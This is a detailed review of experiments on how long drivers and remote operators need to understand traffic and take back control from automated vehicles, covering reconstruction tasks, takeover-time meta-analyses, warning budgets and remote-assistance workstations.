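Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands showed people animated traffic scenes of different lengths, up to twenty seconds, and asked them to rebuild what they had just seen. Viewers stopped getting better at placing the cars somewhere between seven and twelve seconds, but they were still getting better at judging speeds at twenty seconds.

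### Rebuilding a motorway from memory

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people 24 clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane at about 100 km/h. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included the view in three mirrors. Each contained four or six other cars, which stayed in their lanes and kept a constant speed. After each clip, the viewer placed cars on a top-down plan of the road to show where they had been at the end, and marked each one as slower than their own car, equally fast or faster.

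Some scenes are harder to remember than others, so Lu and colleagues divided the viewers into two groups and showed both the same scenes. The two groups' clips of a scene ended at the same moment, but one started earlier. The group with the longer clip made smaller position errors in 20 of the 24 scenes and smaller speed errors in 23.

The average errors come from the master's thesis behind the paper, *A Method for Determining How Much Time People Need to Understand Traffic* (Coster, 2015). Coster counted a real car as matched if the viewer placed a car less than 38 metres from it along the road, and scored each missed car as a 38-metre error.

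| Measure | Four cars, 1 s | Four cars, 20 s | Six cars, 1 s | Six cars, 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the number of cars | 14% | 1% | 19% | 6% |
| Real cars matched | 80% | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| Average position error | 21.2 m | 15.9 m | 19.9 m | 14.4 m |
| Wrong speed judgements | 65.1% | 20.8% | 60.5% | 33.1% |

After only one second, viewers' counts were off by about half a car when there were four cars and about one car when there were six. The match rates are less impressive than they look, because the cars were spread over at most 200 metres of road and a guess would often have landed within 38 metres of a real car. The position error for matched cars hardly shrank with longer viewing, so the extra time seems mainly to have helped viewers notice more cars.

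After one second, by contrast, viewers judged speed little better than if they had guessed at random among the three answers, which would have made them wrong two-thirds of the time.

Lu and colleagues describe an error as levelling off when they could no longer detect an improvement. They detected none in the number of cars between 7 and 20 seconds, or in position between 12 and 20 seconds, but with so few viewers they could have missed a small one. With four cars, the match rate peaked at 96% after 12 seconds and then fell to 90% with longer viewing. Coster suggested several explanations, including that viewers lost interest in an easy scene or forgot the cars that mattered least.

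### When viewers felt ready

To choose the clip lengths, Coster ran a pilot in which seven men watched similar clips of up to 30 seconds. They were asked to press the space bar when they understood the traffic well enough to feel safe taking over, but not to try to be as fast as possible. The quickest response came after 3.05 seconds, and one clip ran to the end without a response.

The pilot offers only thin evidence for Lu and colleagues' summary that viewers generally thought 12 seconds was enough. The software was unstable and recorded only 48 of 70 planned trials. Coster chose 12 seconds because nobody had stopped a clip around that time, leaving a gap between the earlier and later responses. Interviewed afterwards, some of the men said they had felt ready but had waited for a moment that was easy to memorise, such as two cars drawing level. The later responses therefore partly measure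 how people prepare for a memory test.

The main experiment gives another reason to be wary of people's own sense of readiness. Viewers rated 20 seconds as more adequate than 12, although they placed the cars no more accurately. Those who felt short of time did not necessarily do worse than the others.

### Adding a hazard

Nothing dangerous happened in the first set of clips, and viewers had no decision to make. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) therefore added clips in which the car ahead braked to a standstill. They had two opposite expectations. A hazard might make the scene more meaningful and so easier to remember, much as chess experts remember positions from real games better than random ones. Or it might hold viewers' attention so firmly that they miss everything else, as happens to witnesses who stare at a weapon.

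Lu and colleagues analysed results from 32 people. The hazard clips lasted 1, 3, 6 or 9 seconds and ended with a stopped car about 20 metres ahead, too close to avoid by braking. In some clips a car blocked the left or right lane, and in others both lanes were blocked. Viewers had five seconds to choose between steering left, steering right, only braking and not taking over. They then rebuilt the scene.

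The hazard made little difference to how well viewers rebuilt the traffic, except after one-second clips, when it made their position errors larger. When those clips ended, 10% of viewers were looking at the rear-view mirror if there was a hazard, compared with 48% if there wasn't. So a driver who gets a single look at an emergency will probably see the hazard but little of the other traffic.

Viewers' decisions suffered more than their memory. After three to nine seconds of viewing, they chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard but only 75–80% of the time when there was one. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020), a doctoral dissertation covering both experiments, concludes that people will find it difficult to take over in emergencies. That seems right, but most of the mistakes were cautious. When exactly one side was blocked, viewers chose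 to brake in 50 of 251 decisions and to steer into the blocked lane in only 4. Braking would at least have made the crash less severe. The longer clips also couldn't help much with these decisions, because the blocking cars became apparent only near the end.

The follow-up also raises doubts about what the rebuilding task measures. Viewers who placed the cars more accurately did not make better decisions, although those who judged speeds more accurately tended to. When a car blocked the left lane and viewers correctly steered right, 31% of them left that car off the plan. They may have noticed the car but been unable to report it, or they may have steered right out of habit. If they did notice it, drivers can use some knowledge that the rebuilding task doesn't capture.

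### Why position comes before speed and intention

Viewers can see a car's position in a single frame of video, but they can judge its relative speed only from changes between frames. To do that, they have to find the car and keep watching it, and meanwhile they can't watch other cars closely.

Eye movements fit this account. In the first experiment, viewers divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors at two to four seconds, and from seven seconds on they looked mostly at the road. They also glanced at the mirrors less often as the clip went on. Lu and colleagues infer that people first work out where the cars are and then follow individual ones. However, the eye tracker gave usable data for only 21 of the 34 people and could not distinguish one car from another within the same part of the screen, so the data do not show which cars people watched.

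The speeds in those clips were also unusually hard to judge, because the other cars were never more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the viewer's own, and some differed by only 4.5 km/h. If a viewer is catching up at 4.5 km/h with a car 50 metres ahead, after one second the car is still almost 49 metres away and its image has grown by less than 3%. After twelve seconds it is 35 metres away and looks more than 40% larger.

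In the follow-up, any difference in speed between cars was 20 km/h. At that rate, a 50-metre gap shrinks to about 33 metres in three seconds, roughly as much change as the slower approach produces in twelve. In the clips without a hazard, speed errors fell between one and three seconds, then showed no reliable improvement up to nine. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that people don't always need twenty seconds to judge speed. They need long enough to see a change, and the changes in the first experiment were slow. When a hazard was present and the cars around it were braking or accelerating, speed judgements kept improving up to nine seconds.

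Viewers can take even longer to recognise a driver's intention. If the car's movement is the only clue, they have to notice a change in its speed or course, and people can't see acceleration directly but have to infer it from speed over time. A brake light or an indicator can show in one glance what a driver is about to do, so intention isn't always the last thing viewers learn. Lu and colleagues argue that their speed task touches on the third level of situation awareness, because a person can predict where a car will be from its position and speed. But participants didn't have to make such a prediction, and in the first experiment no car did anything unexpected.

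### Warning time and latent hazards

Driving simulators can test foresight more directly by counting how many latent hazards drivers look at after a takeover request. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016), drivers did another task for a minute or more without looking at the road while the car drove itself. A tone then sounded 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared, signalling them to take over. A comparison group drove manually throughout.

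Drivers who never gave up control detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had four seconds' warning before taking over. Eight seconds was the shortest warning tested that let drivers anticipate hazards as well as the drivers who stayed in control. Samuel and colleagues tested no warning times between six and eight seconds, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between the two. The drivers were also younger, and Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, found that experience speeds up the recovery.

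Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) compared four seconds' warning with six. Fifty drivers played a game on a tablet during an automated drive of about 45 minutes that passed eight latent hazards. Drivers given four seconds looked at 29% of the hazards on average, and those given six looked at 47%. The experiment had no group that drove manually, so it is unclear how many hazards an attentive driver would have spotted.

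Drivers spend part of each warning putting down their task and looking up, so they view the road for less time than the warning lasts. An eight-second warning might therefore leave about seven seconds of looking, which is close to the point at which the Delft viewers stopped improving at counting cars. The agreement may be a coincidence, because anticipating a pedestrian behind a van depends on noticing one meaningful object, whereas the Delft task required people to remember all the traffic.

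With longer warnings, the two kinds of time can differ greatly. Tan and Zhang (2021), in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, gave 30 people between 6 and 60 seconds' warning of a motorway exit while they played a game on their phones. The participants watched a video, pressed the space bar when they felt able to take over, and then answered questions about nearby cars, their own speed and their indicators. They got 64% of the answers right with 6 seconds' warning, 84% with 16 seconds and 67% with 60.

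Tan and Zhang conclude that awareness levelled off at 16 to 30 seconds, later than in the Delft experiment, and attribute the difference to their more demanding task. Their participants had to break off a game, take in several kinds of information and decide when to act. But participants could also take over long before the warning ran out, so those given 60 seconds did not necessarily watch for 60 seconds. Each warning time also appears to have had its own exit and traffic, so the high score at 16 seconds may partly reflect an easier scene. Scores improved most clearly on questions about what participants had perceived, and did not rise steadily on questions about what it meant and what to do next.

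### From one second to twenty

Together, the experiments suggest that after one second, a viewer of motorway traffic knows roughly how many cars there are and where most of them are, but can only guess at small differences in speed. If something dangerous is in front, the viewer probably hasn't checked behind.

By three seconds, viewers can match the cars they have noticed to lanes about as well as they ever will. They can usually tell whether they need to take over, and can judge the speeds of cars moving much faster or slower than their own. Their count of the cars stops improving measurably at around seven seconds. Young drivers given slightly longer than that have recovered their ability to anticipate latent hazards.

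By twelve seconds, viewers' sense of the distances between cars has also levelled off. From then on, they mostly learn about slow changes, such as a car gaining on them at walking pace. Even after twenty seconds, viewers in the first Delft experiment misjudged a fifth of the speeds when there were four cars and a third when there were six.

### Would a real driver need more time?

Some features of the Delft experiments probably make these times too short for ordinary drivers. The viewers were mostly men in their twenties at an engineering university, where people tend to have good spatial skills. In the first experiment, they looked at a target for five seconds before each clip, so they lost no time turning away from a phone or game. They knew a test was coming, and two of them kept track of cars on their fingers until the experimenters noticed and excluded their data. The road was always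 straight, and all the traffic appeared on a small monitor, so nobody had to turn their head to check a mirror.

Other features of the task probably make the times too long. Viewers had to report every car, including distant ones behind them that a driver could often safely ignore. They placed the cars one at a time with sliders, and Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Leo Gugerty in which people forgot where some cars were while reporting the others. A driver looking at the road can still see the cars and doesn't have to hold six positions in memory.

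The effect of having no control task is harder to predict. Gugerty found that people remembered dangerous cars better when they controlled the vehicle, but Mackenzie and Harris found that people detected hazards more slowly when driving than when watching a video.

The viewers also differed from most drivers in that they had not seen the surrounding cars before each clip began. But the road, their lane and their own speed were the same in every clip, so they could spend the first second looking for cars instead of working out where they were. A remote operator connecting to a vehicle on an unfamiliar street would have to do both.

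## How quickly drivers take back control in simulators

The Delft viewers only had to look at the traffic, but drivers in a simulator also have to stop what they are doing, take the wheel and avoid a crash. On average, they make their first deliberate input in under three seconds, which is usually too little time to learn where the surrounding cars are. Drivers usually respond later when experimenters give them more time.

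### Five seconds' warning or seven

In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) studied how early a car has to alert a driver who is completely out of the loop. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator built around a full-size car. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The experimenters told the drivers that the system was flawless and they could ignore the road unless they got a takeover request.

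After about fourteen minutes, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the dashboard. At the same moment, the car in front swerved away, revealing a crash in the lane ahead. The time budget before impact was five seconds for half the drivers and seven for the other half. The middle lane was empty, but drivers had to check their mirrors and blind spot to know that. Another 17 people drove the same route by hand and got no alert. After exclusions, the analysis covered 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones.

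Takeover time averaged 2.10 seconds with the five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with the seven-second one. Gold and Klaus Bengler reported in 2014 that drivers with the shorter budget first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5, while those with the longer budget did so after 0.9 and 1.8 seconds. If the drivers in both papers behaved alike, those with the shorter budget had been looking at the road for only about 1.4 seconds when they took over.

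Many of the drivers who changed lanes looked in the side mirror first, but only a minority turned to check the blind spot. Gold and colleagues point out that a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision in either group. Drivers with less time also braked more. Three drivers with the five-second budget made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

Automation made the manoeuvres much rougher. With five seconds' warning, peak acceleration, which includes braking and swerving, averaged 6.8 m/s² after automation and 2.9 m/s² in manual driving. With seven seconds, the averages were 5.7 and 1.8 m/s². Lack of time can't fully explain the difference. Drivers who took over with seven seconds' warning had slightly more time left when they acted than typical manual drivers with five seconds, but they still manoeuvred more violently, probably because they knew less about the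 road around them.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that two extra seconds help. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, and the groups had only 15 and 13 people.

### What lengthens and shortens the response

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, people only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, drivers had a 60-second countdown.

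To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, where little else differed.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
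| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | 5 or fewer |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | 5 or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | 5 or fewer |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | 5 or fewer |

Holding a device delays takeover far more than looking at one. Moving an arm from the task to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request, especially when the arm has far to go. Zhang and colleagues would therefore ban handheld tasks wherever takeovers can be urgent, and suggest that a mounted display could be safer.

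They also built a statistical model that estimates each effect while holding the others constant. It predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. For the most common set-up (a Level 3 car, an urgent situation, an audible request and a hands-free visual task, with no traffic to consider), the model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26 and nearby traffic by 1.20, so a driver with both would take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds. Low urgency alone raises the estimate to 3.43 seconds.

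The effect of practice suggests that many published average takeover times are too short to represent ordinary drivers. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so they often expected the takeover request. A car owner might go months without one, so their response would probably be closer to a participant's first attempt.

Nearly all of the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Takeover time did not differ significantly between simulators with a desktop screen and those with a moving cabin. But drivers can't get hurt in a simulator, so they may be less inclined to hurry.

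Across studies, drivers responded sooner when the situation required a more complex decision. This is probably because experimenters tend to make those situations urgent, and urgency shortens takeover time more than complexity lengthens it.

### Drivers use the time they have

Takeover time depends partly on how quickly drivers can act and partly on how quickly they think they need to. Zhang and colleagues take this distinction between ability and motivation from Heikki Summala's work on braking in manual driving. A driver who has plenty of time can check the mirrors or adjust the seat before touching the controls, which lengthens the measured takeover time.

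Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, reviewed 25 earlier experiments and found that average takeover time rose with the time budget. For the most common budgets, it was 1.14 seconds with three seconds available, 2.05 with four, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven. Most earlier experiments had involved emergencies, although planned handovers will probably be more common, so they then studied what people do when nothing is urgent, such as when a car is about to leave the motorway.

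In Eriksson and Stanton's study, 26 participants drove at 70 mph in moderate traffic. A recorded voice repeatedly told them to resume control, which they had been instructed to do only when they felt safe. The median takeover time was 4.57 seconds when drivers were monitoring the car and 6.06 seconds when they were reading a magazine. The corresponding figure in the studies Eriksson and Stanton had reviewed was 2.47 seconds. The slowest response, 25.75 seconds, came from someone who was not reading.

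The drivers switched into or out of automation every 30 to 45 seconds, so they were neither out of practice nor taken by surprise. They therefore probably chose to take much of the extra time. The frequent switching also gave them little time to get absorbed in the magazine, so the experiment may understate how much reading delays drivers.

The lack of a consistent age effect in Zhang and colleagues' review also supports the motivation account. Several experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people have slower simple reactions, so they should have taken over later if takeover time mainly measured reaction speed. They may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

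Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes an experiment by Payre and colleagues with warnings of 2 and 30 seconds. Drivers took 4.3 seconds on average after the short warning, more than twice the time they had. After the long warning, they took 8.7 seconds on average if they had not yet experienced the emergency, and 6.8 seconds if they had. So there is a limit to how much people can speed up to meet a deadline, and one alarming request may make them respond faster to the next.

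The time budget affects takeover time less as it gets longer, and some experiments show no effect. In results that Liang and colleagues tabulate, Wu and colleagues' drivers took over in 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget, 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second budget, and 3.08 seconds with a fifteen-second budget. Clark and Feng's drivers were slightly faster with 7.5 seconds than with 4.5.

### Why the mean misleads

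Five seconds' warning may be less generous than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds suggests. That average comes mostly from urgent situations, in which people hurried. The distribution also has a long right tail, since most drivers respond within a few seconds of one another but a few take much longer. No one can be faster than average by as much, because a response can't come before the request.

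The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds around the 2.72-second figure measures how much the averages vary between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers, so it doesn't describe this tail either.

Suppose takeover times in one situation have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. The individual times in Eriksson's data had roughly this shape. The logarithms then have a variance of ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223, a standard deviation of about 0.472, and a mean of ln 3 − 0.223/2 ≈ 0.987.

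The median takeover time is then e^0.987, or about 2.7 seconds. The 95th percentile is e^(0.987 + 1.645 × 0.472), about 5.8 seconds, and the 99th is e^(0.987 + 2.326 × 0.472), about 8.1 seconds. One driver in a hundred takes at least 2.7 times as long as the mean.

| Time since the request | Drivers yet to act, lognormal | Drivers yet to act, ordinary bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 41% | 50% |
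| 5 s | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 7 s | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 s | 0.27% | 0.00015% |

A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give almost exactly the right share of drivers still inactive at five seconds. At ten seconds, it would give fewer than two in a million, when the true figure was about one in 370. It would also have 2% of drivers responding before the request.

The skew in this example is realistic. Its mean is 12% higher than its median, the same ratio Zhang and colleagues found in the 14 studies that reported both figures. But the example treats each driver's time as fixed. Some of the slowest drivers would have hurried if they had less time, while others were asleep or had their hands full, and you can't tell them apart from a list of takeover times.

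Published averages can also make drivers look faster than they are, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time and is left out. Since crashes are likely to involve the slowest drivers, Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe time budget based on their averages. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton similarly advise designers to consider the whole range of times.

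### Quick takeovers can be poor ones

Some drivers who respond fast also brake or steer dangerously hard, especially when they have little time or a lot on their minds. In a 2015 review of eleven experiments, Radlmayr and Bengler found that drivers responded later but better when they had more time to take over. They judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. According to Liang and colleagues, Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis also found that the time available affects both the speed and quality of takeovers.

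The UK government commissioned an experiment that shows how a driver can take over quickly without being ready. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes tests of 97 people in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. In each of eight trials, the car drove itself along a motorway for two to four minutes before a beep and a visual alert. There were seven conditions:

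- watching a film on a phone in a dashboard cradle
- playing Tetris on a handheld phone
- reading a magazine
- doing a word search or sudoku
- drinking water
- pretending to eat popcorn, with cotton balls
- no activity

In some trials the car approached roadworks at 68 mph, and the driver had to slow down. In others it was travelling at 37 mph in congestion that then cleared, and the driver had to speed up. Participants had 30 seconds to respond and were told to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe.

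Some drivers took more than ten seconds, the limit in the rules for the first approved system of this kind, although they didn't know about the limit. Some people were putting their things away carefully, and even putting the lid back on a pen could delay them, so a slow response was not always a bad sign.

Phone users were less likely to stop their task, and often continued it while starting to drive. This gave them short takeover times even though their attention was still partly on the phone. Judged by takeover time alone, these would have counted as good takeovers. Participants found it easier to put down a magazine, and their takeover times with that task were short and consistent.

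Drivers using phones didn't always respond quickly. In the roadworks trials, a phone in a cradle significantly delayed drivers, as did the popcorn and word-search tasks. This complicates the suggestion that mounted displays are safer, since a cradle frees the driver's hands but may not make it easier to stop watching a film.

Eye tracking showed that after the takeover request, participants looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors. The mirrors probably seemed less important because participants needed to change speed rather than lane, but braking for roadworks without knowing what is behind is still risky.

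The times from the two sites aren't fully comparable. In London, timing stopped when the driver used the wheel or pedals. In Loughborough, it stopped when the driver said "Ready to drive", after which a researcher handed over control. The activities had no significant effect on how well drivers kept to their lane, perhaps because they varied so much between people.

### Steadying the car afterwards

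*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision, though they still had a takeover time, as every other driver did.

Drivers who carry on driving after a takeover may need much longer to settle. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off a simulated car's automation without advance warning, either at regular intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Eriksson's thesis reports that drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and then up to 40 seconds to stabilise it. A car at 120 km/h travels 1.3 kilometres in 40 seconds. Drivers steadied their steering sooner when the switch came at regular intervals and they could expect it.

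That figure is probably near the high end, because the lack of warning made the task unusually hard. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* reports almost no after-effects when 20 people took over a real car in rush-hour traffic near San Francisco. Slow traffic probably makes it easier to keep a car steady, and these drivers also took over faster with practice.

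Stabilisation time also depends on which part of driving researchers measure. In a 2012 experiment by Damböck and colleagues, four seconds' warning was enough for drivers to keep the car in its lane. They needed eight seconds to drive about as well as people who had been driving manually, including changing lanes in good time for a lane closure. Steering is a well-practised skill that needs little thought, while deciding when to change lanes requires knowing where the other cars are.

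In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues studied the effect of extra time on 16 drivers who could not take over early. The simulated car kept control for either 5 or 50 seconds after the takeover request and then handed over. The researchers divided the next minute of manual driving into five-second slices. After the longer handover, drivers controlled their speed better and seemed more aware of the situation.

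The drivers' gaze direction hardly changed, however. Puzzlingly, drivers who had not been playing a game during the automated drive kept to their lane less well in the first ten seconds after taking back control than those who had. The study had only 16 participants, so this may be chance.

### How much warning should a car give?

Researchers commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control, as in Gold's experiment. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. They concluded that no fixed budget can suit every driver and situation, and proposed that the car predict how long the driver will take and add a buffer.

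One estimate of how large the buffer should be comes from ten experiments. Subtracting the average takeover time from the time budget that each experiment recommended gave an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. By this estimate, most of the warning time should be left for what the driver does after the first input.

Six seconds is only a rough guide. In eight of the ten experiments, the calculation uses the longest or only budget the researchers tried, so a longer one might have worked better. In another experiment, the researchers recommended fifteen seconds, which left a buffer of almost twelve. Without that experiment, the average buffer falls to 5.3 seconds.

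Li and colleagues tested buffers of three, four, five and six seconds in 2021, and four was the shortest that kept collisions within the rate they had set. Suppose a car predicts a takeover time of three seconds, the mean in the lognormal example, and adds a four-second buffer. With that seven-second budget, 41% of drivers would have less than four seconds left when they acted. The budget would have to be 9.8 seconds for 95% of drivers to keep the full four seconds, and 12.1 seconds for 99%. Better predictions for individual drivers would reduce these figures.

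Drivers would also use up some of the buffer, because they tend to take longer when they have more time. In Gold's study, drivers who had five seconds to take over acted after 2.10 seconds. If a car used that figure as its predicted takeover time and added a buffer of 4.9 seconds, the driver would have seven seconds and would probably take closer to 2.89, leaving a buffer of 4.1 seconds. Liang and colleagues recognise that takeover time depends on the time budget and want future models to include this effect.

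Cars already have some of the sensors needed to judge whether a driver is ready to take over. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can detect physical readiness, and cabin cameras can track where the driver is looking, although poor light or an obstruction can prevent this. Measures of mental state, such as heart rate, are less reliable.

Liang and colleagues also warn that a time budget can be too long. They describe an upside-down U, in which takeovers get better as the budget grows and then slowly get worse. There is less evidence for the decline. Beyond a certain point, extra time stops making takeovers safer, and its drawbacks are mainly inefficiency, discomfort and the risk that drivers dismiss an early request as a false alarm. However, older drivers in one experiment preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one.

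Long warnings also require the car to detect problems far ahead. At 120 km/h, a 9.8-second budget means detecting the problem about 330 metres away. Maps can provide far more notice than that for a motorway exit or known roadworks, but not for a crash that comes into view when the car in front swerves. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) therefore limits the proposal to takeovers the car can predict, and leaves sudden emergencies to automatic fallback manoeuvres.

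## How long remote operators need in a scene they have not been watching

The drivers in those simulators were already sitting in the car, and most had seen the road a few minutes before they took over. A remote operator who has not been watching the scene has neither advantage. Only a few experiments have tested anything close to this. In one, people took five or six seconds to choose a direction for a stopped car. In others, they took between half a minute and a minute to help a vehicle from a desk. In one set of field trials, operators needed almost three minutes on average to understand the situation of a vehicle that could not report what was wrong.

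### The argument for a longer delay

In 2021, Mutzenich and colleagues argued that remote operators will take longer than drivers to gain situation awareness. Endsley describes this awareness as something people build up over a mission. Having one operator watch each vehicle all day would cost too much, so operators will join only when a vehicle runs into trouble, without having built up any awareness of the scene. A forward camera also gives them weaker depth cues than the view through a windscreen, and any sound from the street competes with control room noise.

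Mutzenich and colleagues conclude that a longer delay for remote operators is "reasonable to assume", but they did not measure it. Most of the timings they cite come from people in driving seats or from viewers of the Delft motorway clips. In one experiment, drivers who had been playing on a tablet needed five to eight seconds to take back control. They argue that if people with some memory of the road need this long, people with no memory of it must need longer. That inference is fair for the tablet users but weaker for the Delft viewers, who also lacked some of that memory. Mutzenich and colleagues also accept that a vehicle's sensors, and reports from the rest of its fleet, could leave an operator better informed than a driver in some respects.

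In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, Jean Scholtz and colleagues found that remote operators took about 29 seconds to gain situation awareness when the vehicle reported a failed plan, for instance because the ground on its route was too bumpy. When the vehicle requested help without giving a cause, operators took 162 seconds on average.

Remote operators seem to become aware of the situation more than two minutes sooner when the vehicle states the cause of its failure. But Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, took awareness times from an assessment of how ready the technology was, which doesn't randomly assign explanations to failures. A vehicle that can't identify its problem is probably in a more unusual situation than one that can, which may account for some of the difference. There is also no comparison with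 a driver on board.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test that presents the same failures to people in the vehicle and to people at a desk. Remote operators are plausibly slower, but how much slower is unknown.

### Choosing a direction for a stopped car

In the doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) timed people as they looked at street scenes. Mutzenich parked a car in places that an automated vehicle might not be able to handle, such as dead ends, closed gates, roadworks and roads with no-entry signs, and filmed each one with a 360-degree camera on the roof. Participants imagined that an automated car had stopped there, facing the way it would ideally go, and pressed one of four buttons to make it continue, go left, go right or reverse. They could answer as soon as they knew, because the car would wait until the manoeuvre was safe.

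Fifty-two people took part, but technical faults spoiled the data from five of them. Each person watched 60 silent clips, half on a monitor, where they dragged the picture round with a mouse, and half in a headset. On average they decided in 5.81 seconds on the monitor and 4.65 seconds in the headset. They were right 92% of the time on the monitor and 96% in the headset.

On the monitor, people took about 49% longer to decide to reverse than to continue, probably because they had to rule out every other option first. Compared with roadworks, closed gates took them 26% longer and objects lying in the road took 22% less time. People got 86% of the roadworks clips right, compared with 93% of the dead ends and 95% of the diversions, although Mutzenich had expected roadworks to be the least demanding because workers signalled which way to go.

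Of the published experiments that report times, this one comes closest to an operator joining a scene they have not been watching, but its conditions made the task easier. The car was stationary, the weather was dry, and everyone had practised on eight clips with feedback when they answered correctly. The researchers had also discarded 22 of their original 90 clips because the correct answer was debatable, and real requests for help will include many such scenes. Some participants may have recognised the location, since Mutzenich filmed partly on a university campus and recruited partly from the same university. Timing began when the scene appeared, so the times exclude noticing an alert and connecting to the vehicle.

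The remote operators' decision times are close to the 4.57 and 6.06 seconds that Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took to resume control when nothing was urgent. An operator who has not been watching a scene can therefore decide quickly when the question is narrow and the answer is visible. The similar times don't show that remote operators are as quick as drivers, because the operators pressed a button while the drivers took control of a moving car.

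People can also answer a narrow question correctly while knowing little else about the scene. In another of Mutzenich's experiments, 94 people watched driving videos online and then answered questions on all three levels of situation awareness. They got about half the answers right, and the score fell considerably when Mutzenich counted only the correct answers they felt confident about.

### Helping a vehicle from a desk

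A remote assistant has to read the request, look at several screens and enter an instruction that the vehicle can follow. *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a seven-screen desk at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The 34 participants were aged 23 to 31, and all had the kind of technical qualification that German law requires for the job.

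In each trial, a simulated automated vehicle stopped and sent a request with a short description of the problem and a suggested action. There were three scenarios:

- Buildings reflected in a puddle looked like a possible obstacle, and the assistant cleared the vehicle to continue.
- A parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the assistant placed waypoints on a touchscreen to lead the automated vehicle round it.
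- The road was closed, and the assistant chose another route.

Remote assistants with no other task took 6.4 to 7.6 seconds on average to accept a request. They then took 33 seconds to deal with a puddle, 51 with a parked vehicle and 46 with a closed road.

Participants also repeated the scenarios while listening to a string of digits and judging whether each one matched the digit one or two places earlier. They were 6.8 seconds slower with the two-place version than with the one-place version, but neither differed reliably from having no digits. Practice may explain this, because everyone did the scenarios without digits first. The digit task did not reliably change how quickly people accepted requests, which suggests that a prompt click on "Accept" is a poor indicator of how much attention an operator has to spare.

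*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compares three ways for a remote operator to instruct a vehicle. With a touch pen, participants labelled the obstacle (as free, static or dynamic), drew a path for the vehicle, or tapped waypoints. Each of the 18 participants used all three methods on recordings of the same six real streets, which were filmed on a rainy day and included intersections, narrow roads and construction zones. The differences in time between the methods were not statistically significant.

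| What the assistant had to do | Average time after accepting the request | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Label an obstacle | 28.1 s | Nick and colleagues |
| Clear the vehicle to pass a puddle | 33.4 s | Schrank and colleagues |
| Draw a path | 33.6 s | Nick and colleagues |
| Tap waypoints round an obstacle | 36.3 s | Nick and colleagues |
| Choose another route | 46.3 s | Schrank and colleagues |
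| Set waypoints round a parked vehicle | 50.8 s | Schrank and colleagues |

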